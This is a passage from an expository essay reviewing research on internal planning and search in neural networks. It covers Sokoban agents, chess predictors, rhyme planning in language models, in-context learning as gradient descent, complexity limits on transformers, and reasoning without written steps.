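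The team then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box by either kind of route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Edits with random probes did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

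Two results connect the plans to the benefit of extra time. While the agent stood still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its eventual actions more and more accurately. The network also began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as its plans became decodable.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent also takes extra time to plan. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts to circle, and they improve faster than usual while it circles. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent could solve some levels only with this wait. Without it, the agent tended to push the first box in those levels onto a target too soon.

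Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that none of this established search, because a network could repeatedly improve a single plan without comparing it with another. They found no representation in the network of how good each plan was, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A\* had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

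A year later, the same group described the mechanism in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these channels represent paths. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

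Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares. The network builds this path roughly as follows:

1. It activates a "down" channel at the box and a "right" channel next to the target.
2. Small filters copy the "down" activity one square further down, and copy the "right" activity one square back from the target. Repeating this extends both ends of the path.
3. Other filters pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which allows the path to turn a corner where the two ends meet.
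4. If an extension reaches a wall, the wall contributes a negative value. The same filters carry that value back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.
5. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route became slightly stronger and eliminated the other within two steps. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the strength of the filters in step 2 by 1.4. The network then solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

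This is search by the definition used here, because the network develops several partial routes, weakens those that hit obstacles, and selects among the rest. Its selection criterion is unusual in that it has no score for a whole route. It tends to select shorter routes mainly because they connect the box to the target sooner. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also finds the shortest path without such a score, by extending all paths at the same rate and stopping when the first one arrives. This supports the second of the three claims, a search procedure specific to one domain. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of the same design that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but that network was trained separately, so this isn't evidence that one procedure handles both games.

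Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer. This is less certain, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The path channels resemble a record of how promising each push is, with positive values spreading from targets and negative ones from walls. But they leave out the reward's penalty for each step, and the preference for short routes exists only in how quickly paths grow.

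The agent also learned differently from a predictor. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving levels, so better planning directly increased its reward, whereas a predictor improves its score only by matching what someone else did. The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce search in a network of only 1.29 million parameters, but they can't show that learning to predict would do the same.

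### Networks that predict human moves

The Maia networks learn only to predict which move a person would play, so they are the closest test in chess of the original claim. Human players search, and stronger players tend to look further ahead. If predicting a searcher requires search, a network should rely on more look-ahead when it predicts a stronger player.

Maia-3, the latest version, takes the player's rating as an input, so researchers can change the strength of the predicted player without changing the network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study where in the network the computation happens. Maia-3 has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed the heads one at a time, measured how much the score of a particular move changed, and calculated the average depth of the effect:

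depth = Σ (layer number × total effect in that layer) / Σ (total effect in that layer)

If layers 3 and 5 had equal effects and the others had none, the depth would be 4. Litman began with forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The depth increased at each of the 18 rating steps.

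A shift to later layers doesn't necessarily mean that the network is considering later moves, though it looks like what the claim predicts. Quiet moves that threaten nothing also shifted deeper. Blunders that lose a piece shifted deeper by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though most of them became much less likely as the rating rose. If look-ahead caused the shift, puzzles with longer solutions should show more of it. Litman compared each puzzle's solution with the network's best other move in the same position. The solution's extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, and these estimates overlap within their margins of error. For sacrifices, which usually make sense only because of what follows, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero.

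Litman's results show that the network processes moves differently when it predicts stronger players. They don't support even the weakest claim about search, because the experiment measured how much each layer mattered for a single move and didn't look for representations of later moves or comparisons between lines of play.

Another approach is to add an external search and see whether predictions improve. If a network already performed an equivalent search in its forward pass, the external one should add little. Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took networks trained to imitate human chess and Go players and added a tree search with a penalty for departing too far from the network's own predictions. The combination predicted human moves more accurately than the network alone, and also played better. The penalty matters because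 a search has to be about as limited as a person's own to predict that person well, and an unrestricted search finds good moves that people miss.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess system trained on records of human games to predict both a player's move and how long the player will think. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts the player will think longer. Against online opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 Elo points, a closer match than the same system achieved without search or with a fixed amount of it. This measures how well Allie matches people's strength, which isn't quite the same as how well it predicts their moves.

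These results suggest that a search could still improve the imitation networks' predictions. The networks predicted human moves fairly well without an equivalent search, which weakens the claim that a good predictor of human players must contain one. But the results also imply that a network could lower its loss by learning to look ahead, so training puts some pressure on it to do so. Patching activations on the squares of later moves in Maia-3, as Jenner and colleagues did in Leela, and repeating the test at different ratings would show whether Maia-3 has learned to look ahead.

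## Planning and optimization inside language models

The chess and Sokoban networks each learned a single game. A language model learns to predict text on every subject, and much of that text was written by people who thought ahead as they wrote. This makes language models a better place to look for a general planner. Researchers have found that language models plan some rhymes and some points of grammar in advance. They have also found a form of optimization in small transformers trained on regression problems.

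### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in a rhyme. A model could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the last word first and write toward it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, and they expected it to improvise. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

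The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green" at different token positions, one at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.

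The planned word affected the rest of the line too. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

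"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku in only about half of the poems studied. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some of the features.

### Whether two candidate words amount to a search

If the network compares "rabbit" and "habit" on rhyme and sense and keeps the better one, it meets the weakest claim about search. Experiments show that both words are active and that the network uses "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed, but simple association could produce the same result. The sound of "grab it" might activate every word with a similar ending, the mention of a carrot might add support for "rabbit", and the most active word would be chosen. Llama3-8B's rules for adding numbers combine their support in much the same way. Nobody has shown that the network works out a line for each ending and compares the two.

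The "green" experiment suggests that the network doesn't change its target word later, because the model still wrote a sensible line leading up to "green" even though that word doesn't rhyme with "light". Once the target word is set, the process looks more like what Demski called control, since it steers a single line toward a fixed end.

The same experiment shows a limited form of the property that Wentworth considered essential to general-purpose search. When the researchers gave the mechanism a different goal, it usually found a way to reach that goal, but every goal they tried was a word to end a line with.

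### Planning in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so outside researchers have looked for similar planning in models they can download. Much of their disagreement comes from what they count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
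- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent Austin before it writes "is". That would satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

A probe can't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the last token of the prompt. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

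Their simplest test of planning used English articles. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All did well when the right article was "a", which is more common. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. In a similar test, models had to do a subtraction and choose "is" or "are" to match the result. Models with at least 8 billion parameters succeeded, while smaller ones could do the subtraction but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", no model chose "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it.

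Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the features for the planned word caused the model to choose the right article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying their activity by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong. The effect was much weaker when they froze the model's other features. This suggests that the features for "accountant" act partly through intermediate features that favor "an", and not only through a chance resemblance between the representations of the two words.

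When writing couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen-3 models usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they retrieved the sound they had to match from the first line, which is close to the improvisation that the Anthropic researchers had expected from Claude. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, so Hanna and Ameisen credit these models with forward planning. But the lines written under this intervention didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original lines did. A few features prepared short phrases, such as "in the night", and these were more common in larger models.

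### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether other models use the newline as Claude does. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline much better than from the tokens after it. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal state at one token with the state from a couplet that needed a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that had the other couplet's rhyme after the state was replaced in every layer.

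| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline, mostly through five attention heads. The other models kept reading that word as they wrote the second line. These results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

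Both papers found that information about a coming rhyme becomes clearer as models grow, and that most open models don't seem to plan couplets as Claude does. When researchers edit the end of the first line, a Qwen model changes its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, while Ma and Rui say the model is conditioning on the rhyme word. The second description is safer, because editing the word to be rhymed would also change the output of a model that improvised. The papers also differ on scale. Planning improved fairly steadily with size in the Qwen-3 models, but size alone can't explain which models use the newline, since a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. Ma and Rui didn't test whether Gemma-3-27B plans backward.

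Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's the Plan?* and report planning in all 23 open models they studied, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters. After a model had written the second line of a rhyming couplet, they removed that line's last word and the whole first line, then had the model finish what was left. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme. They also steered models at the end of a question toward an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", which made the models use "a" more often and "an" less often.

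This conflicts less with Hanna and Ameisen than it seems to. Beating chance is an easy test to pass, and shifting how often an article appears is easier than reliably choosing the right one. Backward planning in the smaller models is probably weak rather than absent.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the original experiment in Gemma 2 2B and found that the effect depended on the position of the intervention. A feature for "around" raised the word's probability from almost zero to 46%, but only when injected at the last token of the prompt. At that position the model is about to produce its next word, so this doesn't show that it had planned the word earlier. A correction in July 2026 added that the same intervention has no effect at the newline in either of the two small models tested.

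### Learning from examples as optimization

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the forward pass runs a learning algorithm on the examples, which would be direct optimization.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied this in linear regression. The prompt contains *N* pairs of an input x_i and an output y_i, all produced by the same unknown matrix *W*, followed by a new input. The usual way to find *W* is to minimize the squared error:

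L(W) = (1/2N) · Σ ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes *W* by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) · Σ y_i (x_i · x_new)

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right *W* is 2, and let η be 0.2. The first step moves *W* from 0 to 1, and the next two move it to 1.5 and 1.75. For a new input of 3, the predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

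The formula for ŷ also describes attention. An attention layer compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier tokens, weighting each by how well it matches. Here the match is x_i · x_new and the information is y_i. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of linear attention, a simplified version that doesn't make the weights add up to 1, can perform this update exactly.

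To check whether training finds this solution, they trained a single layer on a stream of random regression problems with ten examples each, rewarding only accurate predictions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had built by hand. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer became inaccurate in the same way as a gradient step, which a method that was only similar might not have done. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that for one such layer, on data of this kind, a gradient step gives the lowest possible loss.

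Networks with more than one layer did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer network, they had to tune ten extra numbers to get a close match, so the evidence is weaker than for a single layer. The match was also worse with standard attention.

These networks are predictors that learned to optimize because it lowered their prediction error. They show that a transformer can learn to carry out the steps of a fitting procedure in a single pass, at least for linear problems, and TabPFN might do the same.

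Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent is the standard example of an optimizer, which supports the label. But Hubinger and colleagues also required an explicitly represented objective. In the hand-built version, the layers update the remaining error on each example but never compute the total loss. The process also isn't search in the sense used here, because it repeatedly improves one estimate without comparing it with another, and with one layer it is hardly more than a weighted sum.

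### The dispute over large pretrained models

The regression networks were trained only on regression problems. It is much less certain whether models trained on ordinary text learn from examples in the same way.

The case for optimization inside language models rests mostly on what the architecture can do. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) lists proofs that transformers can implement several standard fitting methods, including least squares, ridge regression and Lasso. It also cites Dai and colleagues, who used the similarity between attention and gradient updates to argue that language models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. When von Oswald and colleagues put each input and output in separate tokens, a two-layer network used its first layer to copy them together before taking a gradient step. Earlier research on in-context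 learning had also found attention heads that copy information.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that none of this shows what pretrained models do. They tested the language model LLaMA-7B on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's answers changed when the examples were reordered. They also fine-tuned the model on the examples it would otherwise have seen in its prompt. The fine-tuned model ranked possible next tokens quite differently from the prompted model and needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

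LLaMA's weights also differ from the hand-built ones. At LLaMA's size, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers that determine how tokens match to be zero, and a far smaller share of LLaMA's are zero.

These are good arguments against the exact equivalence that Dai and colleagues claimed, but they are weaker against a looser version. A model could take gradient-like steps that give more weight to recent examples, which would make its answers depend on the order of the examples. Weights other than the hand-built ones can also produce a gradient step, so a model whose weights don't match them could still be taking one. The optimization might also act on a small model encoded somewhere in the network's activity, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every possible location. But their experiments don't support the looser version either, and Shen and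 colleagues suggest that the model may mostly recognize a familiar task from the examples and use what it already knows.

### What a general planner would have to do

Claude's planning covered one line of verse, and the article test covered two or three words. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary prose, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The regression networks accept any set of examples, but the goal is always to fit a linear rule or something close to it. A person could change the target word or the data, but couldn't use either mechanism to plan a journey.

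Models also seem to use separate mechanisms for different kinds of planning. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering a rhyme to two attention heads, which contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise concluded that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with the kinds that reduce their loss most.

Strong evidence for a general planner would be a single set of components that represents the goal and is used in very different tasks. Researchers could replace the goal in those components with "end on this word" in a poem, "trade queens" in a chess game and "arrive before noon" in an itinerary. The model would have something like Wentworth's general-purpose search if its first answer achieved the new goal each time, without written reasoning, and if switching off the components disrupted all three tasks but not simple recall.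 The goals should include combinations absent from training, since a model might have learned a separate response to each familiar one. To show search in the narrower sense, researchers would also have to find several candidate plans inside the network and change which one it chose by altering how it evaluated them.

Nobody has reported such a result for any of these models. But they are all small or old by current standards, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so larger models might have more general mechanisms.

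## How much search fits in one pass, and what written reasoning adds

Larger models may search in more general ways, but a transformer has only a fixed number of serial steps in which to compute each token. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and every position has 30 legal moves. Its search tree ends in 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. Examining them one at a time takes at least 810,000 steps, while a large language model has on the order of a hundred layers.

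A network could in principle do the same search in parallel. Its early layers would compute the 30 positions after one move, then the 900 after two, and so on up to 810,000. Later layers would work back through the tree, keeping the best move for whichever side is to play. This takes about eight rounds, four out and four back, so the obstacle is storing the positions rather than the number of layers. Leela's BT4 network has one token for each of the 64 squares, so each token would have to hold more than 12,000 positions at once. Looking a fifth move ahead would add only two rounds but multiply the number of positions by 30.

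Chess engines avoid most of this work by checking replies one after another. Once an engine finds one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move. With the best possible ordering, this method (alpha-beta pruning) examines only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions. But what the engine can skip depends on the results of earlier work, so it saves computation by taking more serial steps. A forward pass is poorly suited to this method because it can do a lot of computation at once but can't take many serial steps.

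### The circuit class TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this limit into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and tests whether at least, or at most, *k* of them are 1. Given 110011, a gate that tests for at most three 1s outputs 0, because there are four. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve under two conditions as the input length *n* grows:

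- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same.

The theorem uses the uniform version of the class, in which a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for every *n*. Without that condition, a designer could build different stored advice into the circuit for each length. (Some problems probably stay hard even then.)

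Merrill and Sabharwal assume that every number inside a transformer reading *n* positions of text has about log *n* bits of precision, which is enough to point to any of those positions. Under this assumption, they prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰. Roughly, this is because attention adds up information from *n* positions, threshold gates can add *n* numbers in a fixed depth, and a fixed number of layers only multiplies that depth by a constant. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

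Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of *n*. They also believe that it is smaller than NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved either. If they are right, no transformer can solve the following problems exactly in one pass for inputs of every length:

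- **SAT:** decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true.
- **Planning:** decide whether any sequence of the available actions reaches a goal.
- **Horn-SAT:** decide whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent.
- **Context-free recognition:** decide whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence.

SAT and planning are typical search problems, but Horn-SAT needs no trial and error. A program can apply the rules until nothing new follows and then check for a contradiction. Horn-SAT is still difficult because each conclusion may depend on the one before, so the chain can get longer as the number of rules grows. Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes systems of linear equations, which Gauss-Jordan elimination solves without searching. The theorem therefore limits long chains of dependent steps, whether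 or not they are part of a search.

Shallow search is compatible with the theorem. If every position offers *n* moves, a tree four moves deep has n⁴ final positions, which is a fixed power of *n*, and four rounds of choosing the best move take a fixed circuit depth. As long as a circuit in TC⁰ can evaluate a single position, the whole search is in TC⁰. If the search has to go *n* moves deep, there are nⁿ final positions and *n* rounds, so this construction exceeds both the polynomial size and the constant depth that TC⁰ allows.

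Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the theorem doesn't support definite conclusions about small inputs. A large enough network of fixed depth could handle any fixed amount of look-ahead on chess's 8×8 board, so we can't use the theorem to determine how far Leela's networks search. It does suggest that as the problems get longer, any transformer will eventually fail to solve them in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, because the parallelism that makes training on a massive scale practical also keeps the computation shallow.

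### A predictor that learned graph search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on one of the simplest search tasks. The input gives a graph's one-way links, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the network has to predict the next vertex on a path to the goal. One of their examples presents this task as a proof that Alice, a mammal, can shiver. Mammals have fur and are warm-blooded. Animals with fur shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. The right first step is "Alice is warm-blooded", but choosing it over "Alice has fur" requires looking at what follows from each.

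Saparov and colleagues trained the networks to predict the next vertex, with the usual cross-entropy loss. What the networks learned depended heavily on the graphs in the training data. Simple random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers therefore generated a balanced set, in which long searches were as common as short ones and simple shortcuts didn't help. After training on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 vertices each, a six-layer network got nearly every new graph right.

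To find out how, they changed attention weights and input vertices one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They found that the token for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, a vertex can add the set of another vertex at the edge of its own set. If A's set extends to B, and B's set extends to C, then A's set now extends to C. The distance covered can double with every layer, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. In the example, "can shiver" ends up in the set for "warm-blooded" but not in the set for "has fur", which determines the answer. The researchers analyzed 2,000 graphs this way and found the merging mechanism in nearly all of them, but not in an untrained network.

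This is search by the definition used here, because the network tests which of several possible next vertices leads to the goal and returns one that does. It also accepts any vertex as the goal, so it has the retargetability that Wentworth wanted, though only within this task. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the network learned to search purely by training on prediction. But the researchers designed the training data so that only search would work, and nobody does that for ordinary text.

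With eight layers and a fixed width, fewer of the 14 training runs succeeded as the maximum graph size increased, until almost none did. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the graphs at 31 vertices and varied the size of the network, but larger networks didn't reliably need less training to find the solution. They conclude that making models bigger is unlikely to produce robust search. Their networks were tiny compared with language models, though, and they allow that much larger models might behave differently.

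Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a more hopeful explanation for some failures of this kind. They studied a simplified transformer that decides whether two vertices are connected. They proved that *L* layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices. Three layers can therefore handle a diameter of 27. If most training graphs are within this capacity, the model learns the exact algorithm. Graphs beyond it push the model toward a rule of thumb based on how many links each vertex has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training graphs were kept within capacity.

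Limited depth can't fully explain what Saparov and colleagues found. Their eight-layer networks could in principle cover 256 steps, and no path in a graph of 31 vertices is longer than 30, but the networks often failed to learn to use that depth.

This kind of search needs few layers because the length of the paths found can double repeatedly. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses this doubling in a proof, where a path of up to 2*r* links splits into two paths of at most *r* links, which an earlier layer has already found. A hundred layers could then cover far longer paths than anyone would need. But the method requires a token for every vertex. In a chess game, the vertices are positions, and the input contains only the current one. The network would have to construct the other 810,000 itself, so success at searching a graph given in the prompt doesn't imply that a network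 can search a game tree.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before answering. It removes the fixed limit on serial steps because each written token can carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first. A model with a hundred layers that writes a thousand tokens can therefore take up to 100,000 serial steps.

As Saparov and colleagues mention, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a later paper that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes down each step the machine takes and reads it back to work out the next. A problem in P needs a number of machine steps bounded by some power of *n*, so a chain of thought of roughly that length is enough to solve it. A chain of polynomial length can't solve problems outside P, because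 an ordinary computer could run all of the transformer's passes in polynomial time.

With written reasoning, a model can therefore solve Horn-SAT and linear equations. It probably can't solve the hardest cases of SAT, because a chain of polynomial length would be enough only if P equals NP. Trying every assignment of 50 variables could take 2⁵⁰ lines of text, or about 10¹⁵.

A procedure that a transformer can represent may still be hard for it to learn. Saparov and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the next step of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backs up to the last unexplored branch. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, because each step requires little look-ahead. The task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but this didn't reduce the total computation because each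 example took more to process.

Written steps also don't help with a predictor's training task. A network that has to factor a product from Yudkowsky's list can't insert its own working before the answer. It can use only the preceding text, which seldom includes the writer's failed attempts.

### Search as text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the text includes failed attempts. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 22, a player might start with 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 + 7 = 27, find that neither 27 + 9 nor 27 − 9 gives 22, and go back to 20. The player could then try 9 − 7 = 2 and reach 20 + 2 = 22. A record of only the best path would leave out the failed attempt through 27.

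The team had conventional search programs solve such problems and record every step, including dead ends. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that only 57% of the 500,000 records ended in a correct solution. A transformer trained from scratch to predict the records had 25% higher search accuracy than one trained only on the best paths.

The records had to fit in the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), an exhaustive search can easily exceed that limit, so Gandhi and colleagues used rule-of-thumb search programs, which produced shorter records but solved fewer problems.

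The model learns this search entirely from prediction, but not in the way Yudkowsky's argument requires. It doesn't have to discover that a good answer comes from comparing alternatives, because the text already shows the comparison. Most single steps are also easy to predict. After "27 + 9 =", predicting the next number takes only arithmetic. The search happens across the sequence of passes, and a network could produce it without searching within any single pass.

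Current reasoning models get much of this ability from reinforcement learning, which is separate from their training on prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn this way to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes in a long chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka explains in an article on Astra that this training typically rewards the model when a program can verify that it has succeeded. Training on prediction comes first and gives the model its knowledge of the subject and of how people write out a calculation, notice an error or start again. Reinforcement learning then makes the model propose, check and backtrack more often where this leads to correct answers, even if no person has written a chain of thought like the one it produces.

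A reasoning model can apply the same search habits to a chess position, a travel itinerary or a theorem, with the goal stated in the prompt. This is closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search than anything researchers have found inside a forward pass. But developers rewarded these models for solving problems, so their written searches are poor evidence that learning to predict would have been enough to produce such search.

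### What models solve without writing

Tests that forbid written reasoning are closer to the predictor's situation, although the models tested have also had reinforcement learning. In a common test, a model must combine two facts that it knows separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Models could do this when they first wrote down that the performer was John Lennon, but often failed when they had to answer immediately.

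In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had models answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. Putting irrelevant text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. A follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out the steps, and that accuracy on two-fact questions rises smoothly with more filler or more repetitions of the question.

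Filler text is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. It only gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel. The improvement from filler therefore suggests that models were limited by parallel computation as well as by serial steps.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a large advance. Rohan Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. One question starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and then name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly.

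| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can take about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Both models failed every time on a message in an unfamiliar cipher. The question set is small, and a model may sometimes guess an answer without taking every step. The questions also test chain length more than search, because most steps have only one right continuation.

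*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a much wider range of tasks, drawn from 37 benchmarks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon is estimated at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. Subramani's estimate for earlier models is two to three minutes.

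The estimate is rough. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so too few tasks were hard enough to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gives 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data justified this assumption. Under the other assumptions the researchers tried, the typical estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The Stack quotes the country's AI minister as saying its tests found Astra could solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning".

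The results for single benchmarks are more useful for judging search.

| Benchmark | Astra's accuracy | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Puzzle Baron puzzles | 35% | 1.6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs) | 70% | 17 seconds |
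| KenKen (a number-grid puzzle) | 15% | 15 seconds |

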